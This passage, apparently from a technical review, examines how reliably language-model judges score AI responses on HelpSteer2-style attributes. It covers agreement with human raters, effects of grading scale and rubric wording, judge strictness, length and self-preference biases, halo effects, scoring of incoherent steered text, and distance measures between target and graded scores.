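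When an attribute varies little, a grader can have a small mean absolute error without reading the responses. In HelpSteer2, the average coherence score is 3.64 and no score is above 4, so a program that gave every response a 4 would have a mean absolute error of only 0.36 points and a kappa of 0. For such an attribute, a small error means little unless the study also reports the error of a constant guess.

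### Tracking human scores and matching them

The largest comparison of these two abilities comes from Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*. They had 54 language models decide how well an answer to a question matched a reference answer: not at all, partly or fully. Three experts scored each of the 1,994 answers in the same way. The study used the basic form of kappa, which counts only exact matches:

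κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e),

where P_o is the share of cases on which two raters agree and P_e is the share expected by chance. Between the experts, kappa averaged 0.801.

Of the 54 models, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average expert score. Only 27 of these also agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, or better. The other nine gave scores that rose and fell with the experts' scores but matched them less often than another expert's would. Han and colleagues illustrate this with a judge that scores every answer 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1. Its correlation is 0.95, but its kappa is 0.45.

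This task is favourable for a judge because it supplies the correct answer and allows only three scores. The best judges reached a kappa of about 0.81. That level of agreement may not hold for verbosity on a five-point scale, where no reference answer exists.

Grading student work is closer to scoring a response on several attributes. *Evaluating the Reliability and Agreement of Rubric-Guided LLM Scoring Versus Human Grading* (2026) compares ChatGPT with two instructors on 930 written answers from three university courses. All three graders gave each answer five scores from 0 to 3, for a total of up to 15. The intraclass correlation between the two instructors' totals was 0.82, while ChatGPT's totals had a correlation of 0.70 with one instructor's and 0.77 with the other's.

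ChatGPT's mean absolute error against the average of the two instructors' scores was 1.6 points out of 15. The study's limits of agreement, which should contain about 95% of the differences, run from −4.2 to +4.0 points, so ChatGPT was neither too strict nor too lenient on average but could be four points off for a particular student. On a 0-to-4 scale, the average error would be about 0.4 points and the limits about 1.1 points either way. Errors on single attributes are probably larger in proportion, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel in a total.

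On each of the five criteria, ChatGPT agreed more closely with the instructors' average than the instructors agreed with each other. This comparison favours ChatGPT, since an average of two people's scores contains less random error than one person's score. The study also uses ICC(3,1), which by convention means the consistency form, so its intraclass correlations would not fall if one grader were stricter than another by a constant amount.

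### The voice-agent study

Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, found that judges could be far from human scores while still agreeing on what an AI system did well or badly. They collected 242 customer-service conversations between voice agents and users, 120 in retail and 122 in telecom. Three trained annotators, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 scored the conversations with the same definitions. A selection of the average scores shows how much the results varied:

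| Measure | Telecom: human | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | Retail: human | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn efficiency | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| User experience | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Safety with irreversible actions | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.43 |

Both judges scored user experience about twice as high as the humans did, but like the humans they rated it well below turn efficiency. Singh and colleagues conclude that rank order is more stable than absolute scores, and cite an earlier essay-grading study that found the same for human, GPT and Claude raters.

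Their own evidence for this is limited. The correlations compare averages for ten measures, so they show whether a judge and a person agree on the agent's strengths and weaknesses, but not whether they would rank two conversations in the same order. In retail, the Pearson correlations were 0.91 for GPT-4.1 and 0.94 for GPT-5, but one measure, a count of turns, raises both figures because its values are around 2 while the others are mostly between 0 and 1. Without it, the correlations fall to about 0.70 and 0.76. In telecom, the correlations were only 0.30 and 0.59 even with all ten measures.

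A plausible cause of the low safety scores in telecom is that the judges were inconsistent about transfers to a human employee. Transferring the call is the safe course when a customer has a locked SIM card, but according to Singh and colleagues, the judges sometimes credited the agent for doing so and sometimes penalised the agent for not finishing the task. All three annotators gave high safety scores, so one unusual annotator can't explain the gap between people and judges.

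On some other measures, the annotators disagreed widely with one another. When they counted the turns an agent needed to recover from an error, their averages for one set of telecom conversations were 1.3, 2.0 and 4.9. A judge that matched one annotator would disagree with the other two.

### Yes-or-no checks

Agreement is higher when a judge only has to decide whether a response meets a specific requirement. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested this with RuVerBench, a set of 2,458 such decisions. In 1,615 of them, the judge checks a research report written by an AI system, averaging about 7,000 tokens. In the other 843, it checks the record of a coding agent's work, averaging about 49,000 tokens. Two groups of people independently labelled every item. They agreed on 90.4% (kappa 0.808) and settled the rest by going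 back to the evidence.

The study reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of met requirements that a judge marks as met and the share of unmet requirements that it marks as unmet. Guessing gives 50%.

| | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| People, against the final labels | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
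| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 51.6% | 61.7% |

The best judges are about as accurate as people, and the comparison, if anything, favors the people. When both groups of people gave the same label, it normally became the final label, which made them right by definition.

These results apply to checklists more than to the HelpSteer scales. Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the requirements they had collected because they were ambiguous or impossible to verify, including any that depended on personal preference. They chose yes-or-no labels because graded scores would have required much more subjective calibration. Small errors still add up over a long checklist. If a judge gets one item in ten wrong and its errors are independent, it marks every item on a ten-item checklist correctly only about 35% of the time. The total can still be right if a wrong yes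 cancels a wrong no.

Agreement also depends on the type of requirement. On research reports, GPT-5.4 scored 95.1% for format but 86.4% for logic. A judge that reliably checks whether a text has two sentences may be less reliable at checking whether the second follows from the first.

### Agreement on each HelpSteer2 attribute

*Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) compares model judges with human ratings on each of the five HelpSteer2 attributes. The paper is mainly about GER-Eval, a framework for testing whether language models can write their own rubrics, but five models from 2024 (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3, Mixtral and Qwen2.5) also applied the human rubrics to 50 items from each of four datasets. Each model scored the responses once with the rubric alone and once with some scored examples.

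The table shows Spearman correlations between grader and human ratings, alongside the final kappa between human raters. These are different measures, so only the patterns down the columns can be compared.

| Attribute | Kappa between people | GPT-4o, rubric only | GPT-4o, with examples | All five judges, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.49 | −0.13 to 0.49 |
| Correctness | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.15 to 0.40 |
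| Coherence | 0.43 | 0.06 | −0.07 | −0.17 to 0.08 |
| Complexity | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.36 to 0.60 |
| Verbosity | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.47 to 0.54 |

People agree with one another most on helpfulness and correctness, but these judges come closest to people on complexity and verbosity. One likely reason is that length and vocabulary are visible in the response itself, while spotting a mistake takes knowledge of the subject. If so, newer models should do better on correctness, and the 2024 results probably understate what current judges can do. Comparable results for 2026 judges are hard to find, so anyone using one on these scales should first check it against human ratings.

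The sample is also only 50 responses, so a measured correlation of 0.3 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.5. The differences between individual judges are mostly within that margin, though the results for coherence are near zero for all five.

Disagreement between people explains only part of the problem. Averaging over several raters removes some of the random error: if one rater has reliability ρ, the average of k raters has reliability

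kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Quadratic weighted kappa is close to an intraclass correlation, so it can serve as ρ. For coherence, the average of three raters with a kappa of 0.43 has a reliability of about 0.69. A perfect grader's correlation with that average would be the square root of 0.69, or 0.83. The judges' correlations were far lower. But most responses have nearly the same coherence score, so a sample of 50 contains few clear differences for a judge to detect.

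Siro and colleagues write that correlations with human scores reach 0.8 to 0.9 for HelpSteer2 as a whole, but the values in their table run from 0.31 to 0.65. Even those are higher than most of the single-attribute results, probably because they pool the five attributes. People and judges both tend to score coherence higher than complexity, which produces a correlation even if the judge can't tell one response from another. A pooled correlation is therefore a poor guide to whether a grader can check a particular attribute.

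Agreement between judges doesn't show that they agree with people. When given only the rubric, the five judges had an intraclass correlation of 0.68 with one another for helpfulness, while their correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.01 to 0.34.

On the other three datasets, the correlations with human scores depended heavily on the type of text. They were 0.77 to 0.82 for everyday dialogue and 0.24 to 0.58 for news summaries, but only −0.09 to 0.30 for summaries of biomedical papers. Siro and colleagues attribute the low biomedical correlations to judges favouring fluent writing over factual accuracy. This can't be the whole explanation, because the judges did just as badly on the readability and coherence of these summaries, which require less specialist knowledge to rate. The human ratings may also be noisy.

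### Human checks on steered outputs

A judge that works on ordinary responses may not work on steered text that repeats itself or becomes incoherent, so several steering papers include a small human check of their steered outputs.

In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) steered models towards five reasoning strategies, such as backtracking to correct a mistake. Three people compared 200 steered outputs with the text the model wrote without steering, and decided whether each steered output showed the strategy more clearly. The graders agreed with the human decision in 82% of cases, ranging from 75% for planning to 85% for two other strategies.

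The 82% agreement is not corrected for chance, so how good it is depends on how often steering worked. If people considered 80% of the outputs successful, a judge that rated every output successful would agree with them 80% of the time. If the judges also rated 80% successful, chance agreement would be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and an observed agreement of 0.82 would give a kappa of 0.44. If people and judges each rated half the outputs successful, the same agreement would give a kappa of 0.64. In the main experiments of Fang and colleagues, the judges rated their method successful in 76% of cases on one dataset and 87% on another, so the true kappa may be closer to 0.44.

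*Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) steered models towards personas such as "humorous" or "evil" and had GPT-4.1-mini score the responses from 0 to 100 for the persona and for coherence. For each score, three people then compared 60 pairs of responses and picked the one that showed more of the persona or was more coherent. They agreed with GPT-4.1-mini 92.8% of the time on the persona and 91.7% on coherence.

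Izawa and colleagues chose pairs of responses with very different scores, one above 80 and the other between 10 and 30. The results show that the judge can tell broken text from coherent text, which the HelpSteer2 comparison could not test because it had hardly any broken text. They don't show whether the judge can tell a 70 from an 80, or whether people would rate a response with a score of 75 as 3 out of 4.

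In *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), people reviewed labels that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had given to 100 outputs. They agreed with 99% of the labels for sentiment, 97% for topic and 89% for formality, but with only 73% of the fluency scores. Fluency was the only property scored from 1 to 5, so it is the most similar to a HelpSteer attribute. The reviewers saw Claude's answers and marked whether they agreed. Someone who sees a 4 may accept it even if they would have given a 3 on their own, so independent ratings would probably have matched less often.

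In *MetaSteer* (2026), a postgraduate student and GPT-4o-mini scored the same 50 outputs under the same prompt. Their intraclass correlation was about 0.70, in the ICC(3,1) form, which conventionally ignores constant differences in strictness. With only 50 outputs, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.8. A check for a target such as [4, 4, 4, 2, 2] would need several people to score steered outputs on the 0 to 4 scales without seeing the judge's scores, and would need to report how often the scores match exactly for each attribute.

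## What moves a score besides the attribute being graded?

A verbosity score should depend only on how verbose the response is, but the same response can get a 2 or a 3 depending on the scale, the wording of the rubric and the choice of judge. Length, authorship and other qualities of a response can also shift its score even when the graded attribute stays the same. Many of these effects push scores in one direction, so a larger sample doesn't cancel them out.

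### The grading scale

People rated HelpSteer2 responses from 0 to 4, but many papers ask a judge for a score out of 9, 10 or 100 and then convert it. This works only if a judge would place a response at the same relative position on any scale. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek-v3.2 and Mistral 7B. The judges and twelve graduate students scored the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. All of them could give fractional scores, so a shorter scale didn't force coarser grades.

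Li and colleagues then compared the six judges' average with the twelve students' average. The agreement figures below are intraclass correlations for absolute agreement.

| Scale | Reliability of the students' average | Reliability of the judges' average | Agreement between judges and students | Average error, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
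| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

Judges agreed best with people on the 0 to 5 scale and worst on the 0 to 10 scale. The difference in average error was small, equivalent to about 0.04 points on a 0 to 4 scale.

The type of task made a much bigger difference. In the next table, the second column shows how well a judge's 0-to-5 scores agreed with its own 0-to-10 scores, averaged over the six judges and all 5,497 benchmark items. The other columns show agreement with the students on the shared items.

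| Benchmark | Same judge, 0–5 and 0–10 | With people, 0–5 | With people, 0–10 | With people, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B (similarity of sentences) | 0.94 | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| ToxiGen (toxicity) | 0.95 | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| MoralChoice (moral judgements) | 0.96 | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.83 | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| SummEval (quality of summaries) | 0.79 | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
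| MT-Bench (quality of open-ended answers) | 0.73 | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

Judges were least consistent across scales on MT-Bench and SummEval, the two benchmarks most like HelpSteer. On MT-Bench, agreement between the two scales was 0.86 for Llama's scores but only 0.43 for Mistral's. The judges also disagreed with one another on both benchmarks. On the 0 to 5 scale, the reliability of their average was 0.63 for MT-Bench and 0.57 for SummEval, compared with 0.90 and 0.93 for the students. This doesn't show in the pooled figure of 0.944 because that figure includes easier tasks. Li and colleagues call this a "reliability illusion".

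The evidence against the 0 to 10 scale is weaker than the evidence for 0 to 5. On MT-Bench, 0 to 10 did best, although 25 items are too few to separate 0.570 from 0.517. Its poor overall result may come partly from a few students, since the reliability of the six men's average fell from 0.904 on the 0 to 5 scale to 0.836 on 0 to 10, while the women's stayed at 0.93. Li and colleagues also reran Llama and Gemini at four temperatures each. In all eight runs, 0 to 5 came first or within 0.01 of first, but 0 to 100 did worse than 0 to 10 in three of them.

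The choice of judge affected agreement with the students more than the scale did. On a scale from 0 to 5, agreement ranged from 0.596 for Mistral to 0.816 for GPT-4o. Li and colleagues did not test a scale from 0 to 4, but it is close to the range that worked best, and its scores can be compared with HelpSteer targets without conversion. The results give little reason to prefer a 10-point or 100-point scale for checking those targets.

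### The numbers and words in the rubric

A judge may also respond to the numbers themselves. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) describes an experiment that reverses a rubric's numbering but keeps its descriptions. For verbosity, 4 would then mean "as short as possible" and 0 "lengthy". A response that used to get a 3 should now get a 1, which converts back to a 3. Judges' scores vary a little between runs anyway, so the experiment uses a repeated run with the normal numbering as its baseline. In all 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, agreement after reversal was no better than this baseline, and reversal affected every judge at least somewhat.

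A judge's tendency to associate high numbers with quality matters most for complexity and verbosity, where a higher number doesn't mean a better response. Such a judge could give a well-written response of average length a 3 for verbosity. Replacing the judge may not help. According to Chen and colleagues, the order of the rubric, the labels of the scores and the score attached to a reference answer can all bias results, and these biases persist across judges because they come from the prompt.

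It is less clear how much the descriptions help. In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024) gave judges increasingly detailed instructions for 34 quality criteria. GPT-4-Turbo's average correlation with human ratings was 0.414 when the prompt asked only about general quality, 0.468 when it named the criterion, and 0.469 when it included a full rubric describing every score. The full rubric raised the correlation for a small Llama model from 0.294 to 0.352 and lowered it for Phi-3 from 0.367 to 0.334. These models are now old, but the result suggests that a judge may apply the meaning of coherence it learned in training even when the prompt supplies another.

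*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that when judges graded exam answers with a detailed rubric, the choice of judge explained only 0.2% of the variance in scores. Without the rubric, scores rose and the judges agreed less. Nearly all the benefit came from the official answer in the rubric, which gives a judge information it may not have. A definition of coherence adds much less. A user checking correctness should therefore supply a reference answer where one exists.

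Two versions of a rubric can also measure different things. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) used a judge to score hints that a model offers during conversations, with either the original prompt from earlier work or a reconstruction from that work's published definitions. On the same 199 hints, the two rubrics' scores had a correlation of only 0.127. When one judge scored the same items twice, the correlation was 0.672, so random variation doesn't explain the gap. Paraphrasing the HelpSteer definitions, for example by describing complexity as intellectual depth, carries the same risk.

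### Repeated runs and different judges

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, separated variation between runs from variation between judges. Twelve models each scored 977 Brazilian practice essays three times, on five competencies worth up to 200 points each. Differences between the essays and their topics accounted for 60% of the variance in total scores. Differences in strictness between judges accounted for 17%, disagreements between judges about particular essays for 14%, and differences between repeated runs for 8%.

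The most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, scored the essays an average of 30 points above the human reference, and the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored them 189 points below it. That 219-point gap averages 44 points per competency, more than the 40 points between neighbouring scores. On a scale from 0 to 4, it would be almost 0.9 points, enough to turn most 2s into 3s. The judges' correlations with the human scores ranged only from 0.47 to 0.56 and didn't show how strict each judge was. On a set of English essays, two trained people differed in average strictness by at most 1% of the scale, while the judges differed by 15% to 33%.

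Averaging many runs reduces only the 8% that comes from differences between runs. In this study, one or two runs per essay were enough for a stable score. Averaging ten runs of a strict judge would give a precise score, but it would still be too low. Setting the temperature to 0 also made scores more repeatable, but it changed each judge's average by no more than 9 points out of 1,000.

A judge's strictness depends on the prompt, so a user can't simply look it up. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the rubrics, the order of the judges from lenient to strict stayed nearly the same for the Portuguese rubric (a rank correlation of 0.89) but changed considerably for the English one (0.56). Strictness can also change between versions of a model.

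*ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026), a study that steers several attributes at once by rotating a model's activations, also compares two judges. GPT-4o-mini scored each target attribute from 0 to 10 and coherence from 0 to 100. As a check, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rescored one complete set of results, from steering Qwen2.5 7B towards traits such as humour, empathy and deception. The two judges' scores correlated at 0.775 for the target traits and 0.860 for coherence.

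With two or three traits at a time, both judges ranked the methods in the same order. With one trait, they disagreed about which of the top two came first. GPT-4o-mini gave ORBIT an average of 3.48 and a simpler method, which adds a steering vector, 2.89, but Claude ranked the simpler method first. Changing the judge therefore reversed a lead of about 0.6 points on a 10-point scale. The correlations also don't show whether a response that gets an 8 from one judge would get an 8 from the other.

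*Shifting the Gradient* (2026), a study of training methods that keep models from picking up bad traits, shows how large a constant difference between judges can be. Several judges scored the same 3,200 responses, in 16 groups of 200, for "evil" on a scale from 0 to 100. The judges' group averages correlated at 0.991 or higher, yet one judge could score about 11 points higher than another throughout, which would be over 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Choosing a different judge would hardly affect which method looks better, but it could change every method's hit rate.

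### The Judge Reliability Harness

A user can test a judge for some of these problems before relying on it. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, present a free program for this from RAND, an American research institute. It starts from responses with known scores and has a language model write altered versions. Another model checks the alterations, and a person can review them. The program then counts how often the judge gives the expected score. Its main tests are:

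- **Exact copies.** The judge scores the same response several times.
- **Layout.** The program adds or removes blank lines, inserts extra spaces or indents lines.
- **Paraphrase.** The wording changes and the meaning stays the same.
- **Length.** One version adds explanation and another is more concise, with the same facts.
- **Label flip.** The new response clearly breaks the rubric, so the judge should change its verdict.
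- **Every score level.** A model writes new responses for each score on the scale.

Dev and colleagues tried it on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. The judges scored student essays from 1 to 6 and gave mostly yes-or-no verdicts on two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and FORTRESS. The table shows how often the judges gave the expected score, averaged over the four models.

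| Test | Essays | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 38% | 68% | 83% |
| Layout (three tests) | 35–53% | 50–62% | 73–83% |
| Paraphrase | 60% | 72% | 58% |
| Longer version | 43% | 77% | 65% |
| Shorter version | 48% | not reported | 73% |
| Label flip | not run | 63% | 50% |
| Every score level | 68% | not run | not run |

Dev and colleagues conclude that judges are less reliable on a scale with several levels than on yes-or-no questions, and that layout changes reduce reliability more than paraphrasing does. The essay results support the first conclusion better than the second. Even on exact copies, the judges gave the expected score only 38% of the time, so layout probably didn't cause most of the misses in the layout tests. The average error was 0.83 points on exact copies, compared with 1.3 for one layout change and only 0.5 and 0.7 for the other two. Each test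 used about ten essays, so a single essay moves a judge's result by about ten percentage points.

The label flips are more worrying. On FORTRESS, the judges gave the expected verdict on only half of the responses a model had rewritten to break the rubric. No judge did best everywhere, and price predicted performance poorly. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest average on both safety benchmarks. Per percentage point of accuracy, it cost about a fourteenth as much as Claude Sonnet 4.5 on FORTRESS and less than a twentieth as much on HarmBench.

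The test that covers every score level is the most useful for checking a target. A user could generate responses with verbosity 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and see whether the judge tells them apart, even if ordinary data contain few responses at the extremes. The judges' average errors on the essays in this test were 0.23 to 0.48 points. However, Gemini 3 Pro had confirmed the intended scores, so the result shows agreement between models, and a user would still need people to score some of the responses.

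### Length

Length should affect a verbosity score, but it shouldn't affect a helpfulness score if the extra words add nothing. If a control method lowers verbosity from 3 to 2 and leaves the content intact, a judge that favours long responses may also give the shorter response a lower helpfulness score. The user would then mistake the judge's bias for a side effect of the control method.

Judges differ in how length affects their preferences. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports a test in which one of two responses had been padded. On a measure where 0 means no preference, two Gemini models and Llama favoured the longer response, at +0.24 to +0.44. GPT-4o was nearly neutral at −0.04, and Claude slightly favoured the shorter response at −0.12. When the shorter response was incomplete, all five judges chose the complete one 88% to 100% of the time.

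*Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports much smaller effects. All 21 judges had a length bias below 0.011 on MT-Bench, and 17 were below 0.005. The paper suggests that length bias has shrunk over two generations of models, though it warns against assuming the same for other rubrics and tasks. The two studies measure the bias differently, so their numbers aren't directly comparable.

Both studies compared pairs of responses, which may exaggerate or hide what happens when a judge scores one response at a time. In a small test of that case with the harness, the average error on the student essays was 0.85 points for the longer versions and 0.83 for the shorter ones, practically the same as for exact copies.

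A detailed rubric can help reduce length bias, and judges given one in the exam study described above showed none. *Judging the Judges* also covers general methods for reducing bias, the best of which improved Claude's results on MT-Bench by 11.5 percentage points and Gemini Flash's by 7.5. Those gains include corrections of errors unrelated to length, and the gains for GPT-4o and Gemini Pro were too small to distinguish from chance.

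### A judge's preference for its own text

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether judges are more forgiving of their own responses. They used requirements that a program can verify, such as "no commas". They measured how often a judge wrongly marks a failed requirement as met, then divided the rate for the judge's own responses by the rate for unrelated models' responses. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

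On IFEval, a benchmark of such instructions, eleven of twelve judges had a ratio above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two, including Qwen3 235B at 1.30. On programming problems, most judges had a ratio significantly above 1, and GPT-5's was about 20. GPT-5's ratio is large because it made few mistakes about other models' code. Overall, it judged about 97% of the programming requirements correctly.

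A high ratio can occur without favouritism, because a model that misunderstands a problem when writing the code may misunderstand it in the same way when judging. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a stricter baseline that compares a judge's preference for its own wrong answer with its preference for a wrong answer from an equally capable model.

Self-preference also occurs with numerical scores. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had nine models answer 596 prompts and score all the answers on six attributes, which three people also rated. Their statistical model, in simplified form, is

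judge's score = a + b × human score + c,

where a reflects how lenient the judge is, b how closely it follows human ratings, and c is a bonus that applies only to the judge's own answers. In their illustration, a is 0, b is 0.8 and c is 0.25. If people give two answers 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the judge gives its own answer 0.65 and the other 0.4.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers too high, two older Claude models showed almost no such bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low. Some judges also gave inflated scores to other models from the same family. Controlling for answer length changed the results little, so a preference for longer answers doesn't fully explain the bias.

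*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found the same preference in rankings of medical answers, where every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did.

Remedies for self-preference have limited effects. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among five judges from different families reduced it on IFEval without lowering accuracy, but did not eliminate it. In the medical study, removing the rubric made little difference, and the preference persisted for seven of the eight judges. Telling the judges who had written each answer reduced the preference by about 8%, so hiding the names does not solve the problem.

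For steered responses, the simplest precaution is to use a judge from a different family than the steered model. Ghasemi and colleagues used OpenAI and Anthropic judges for Llama and Qwen models. This precaution matters most in comparisons between models. If a GPT judge compares a prompted GPT model with a steered Llama, some of the difference in scores may come from the judge's self-preference.

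### When one attribute affects the score of another

A good overall impression of a response can raise its scores on every attribute, which is called the halo effect. This may contribute to the high correlation between helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer2, but the effect is hard to measure because good responses are often good in several ways.

Sunkavalli estimated halo by removing the effects of an essay's overall quality, the judge's strictness and the difficulty of each competency. The remaining correlation between the five competency scores averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. When six cheaper judges scored each competency in a separate call, the median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with decreases for five of the six. Separate scoring takes five calls per essay, and the test doesn't show whether it brought scores closer to human ones.

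People show halo effects too. On the first of two sets of English essays, the judges' median correlation was 0.19, and the trained human raters' were 0.36 and 0.47. On the second, the judges' was 0.37, and the raters' were 0.53 and 0.59. Sunkavalli's original comparison, which used different essays for people and judges, had found the stronger halo effect in the judges, and he considers the question open. Checking a judge's agreement with human ratings can't reveal a halo effect that the people share.

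A halo effect is most likely when a judge returns all five HelpSteer scores in one reply. With the target [4, 4, 4, 2, 2], a good impression of the response would push the first three scores towards their targets and could push complexity and verbosity above theirs. If scoring each attribute in a separate call is impractical for every response, doing it for a sample would show whether the hit rates change.

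### Repetitive and broken text

Strong steering can make a model repeat itself, switch languages or produce gibberish, and judges may still give such text a high score for the target attribute. Ghasemi and colleagues added steering vectors for humour and sycophancy to a Llama model, one layer at a time. The layer with the highest attribute score, 6.1 out of 10, produced mostly gibberish and had a coherence score of only 50 out of 100, so the attribute score alone would have been a poor guide to which layer to use. They also tested their own method on Qwen. Doubling the default strength raised the average attribute score from 3.5 to 4.1 but lowered coherence from 82 to 57. At four times the default, the attribute score stayed at 4.1 and coherence fell to 31.

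Most steering papers therefore add a coherence score, but their prompts define it differently:

- Ghasemi and colleagues ask about grammar, internal consistency and whether the response answers the question. The judge must ignore factual errors, treat difficult vocabulary as neutral and not penalise a response merely for being cut off by the length limit.
- *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) uses a separate judge for fluency, logical structure, grammar and relevance. This keeps the coherence score away from the score for the target trait.
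- *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) has a scale from 0 to 3, with 0 for text that no human would write in that context. Examples are three or more mechanical repetitions, gibberish and a sudden change of language. The judge must ignore profanity and tone, so a model steered towards anger doesn't lose points for sounding angry.
- *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) splits the task in two. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite first decides whether a passage is degenerate and, if so, what type of failure it shows. It checked about 144,000 passages in this way.

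Judges can recognise complete collapse. In *Shifting the Gradient*, GPT-4.1-mini gave a coherence score of 0 to responses from two collapsed models. One response was a string of small words such as "to" and "the", and the other was mostly a repeated programming term. In Izawa and colleagues' human check, described earlier, people and a judge also usually agreed when one response was clearly more coherent than another.

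Partial damage is harder to grade. In *Shifting the Gradient*, five judge set-ups scored the coherence of the same 3,200 responses. The share scoring below 50 ranged from 0.03% to 7.16%, or from one response to about 230. Kappa between the judges was at most 0.364, much lower than their agreement on traits would suggest. A cut-off such as "coherence of at least 50" can therefore exclude very different sets of responses depending on the judge. Ghasemi and colleagues' two judges had a correlation of 0.860, but they could still disagree about which responses fall below a cut-off.

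Some of the sample responses in *ORBIT* get high coherence scores despite containing flawed text. One response, steered to be cautious, advises the reader to "be mindful of energy usage when using electronics" and repeats those words right after the colon. It still gets 95 for coherence, the same as the unsteered response. Another recommends recycling "things that might otherwise think they're trash" and gets 90. These are only two examples, but they suggest that the judge mainly lowers the score for text that is hard to read, and not for fluent sentences that make no sense.

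Removing incoherent responses changes scores more than it changes comparisons between methods. *Shifting the Gradient* recalculates its results for the "evil" trait using only the responses above a coherence threshold. At thresholds of 50, 70 and 85, at least 99.9% of the significant differences between groups kept their direction, but a single group's average trait score moved by up to 15, 31 and 44 points out of 100, respectively. A hit rate could change just as much, so it means little without the threshold and the number of responses removed.

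Automatic measures can catch some of what judges miss. One is perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Murugadoss and colleagues found that perplexity correlated with human ratings of textual quality at 0.51, compared with 0.44 for a prompted judge. It works better for gibberish than for loops, because a repeated sentence is easy to predict, but counting repeated phrases can catch loops. Counting phrases repeated across responses can also show whether steering has made them all alike, which a judge that reads one response at a time can't detect.

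## How is the distance between the target and the result measured?

Suppose a user asks for scores of [4, 4, 4, 2, 2] and a grader gives the response [4, 3, 4, 2, 3]. The response is one point too low on correctness, one point too high on verbosity, and on target for the other three scores. Papers on steering turn such a result into a single number in several ways, so the same response can look like a near miss or a failure depending on the measure.

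### Summed distance and exact hits

The simplest measure adds up the errors and ignores their signs:

d = Σ |r_k − t_k|,

where t_k is the target for attribute k and r_k is the graded score. In the example, d = 0 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 2. Zhang and colleagues report this distance for Pre-Control. Dividing it by the number of attributes gives the mean absolute error, here 0.4 points.

A useful comparison for the distance is that of the same model's responses without steering, which may already be close to the target. The average HelpSteer2 scores are only 2.8 points from this target, while five randomly chosen scores would be 8.4 points away on average, and the largest possible distance is 16.

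The sum also doesn't show how the errors are spread. A response with [4, 4, 4, 2, 4] has a distance of 2 as well, but all of it comes from a single error. Euclidean distance, √Σ(r_k − t_k)², is 1.41 for the first response and 2 for the second.

A hit rate counts only the responses that meet the target. For an exact hit, all five scores must match, so [4, 3, 4, 2, 3] is a miss, just as [0, 0, 0, 0, 0] would be. Exact hits become rare as the number of attributes grows. If a model hits each attribute with probability p, and the hits are independent, it hits all k attributes with probability p^k:

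| Number of attributes | 70% per attribute | 90% per attribute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 90% |
| 2 | 49% | 81% |
| 3 | 34% | 73% |
| 4 | 24% | 66% |
| 5 | 17% | 59% |

To hit all five targets half the time, a model would need a rate of 87% on each.

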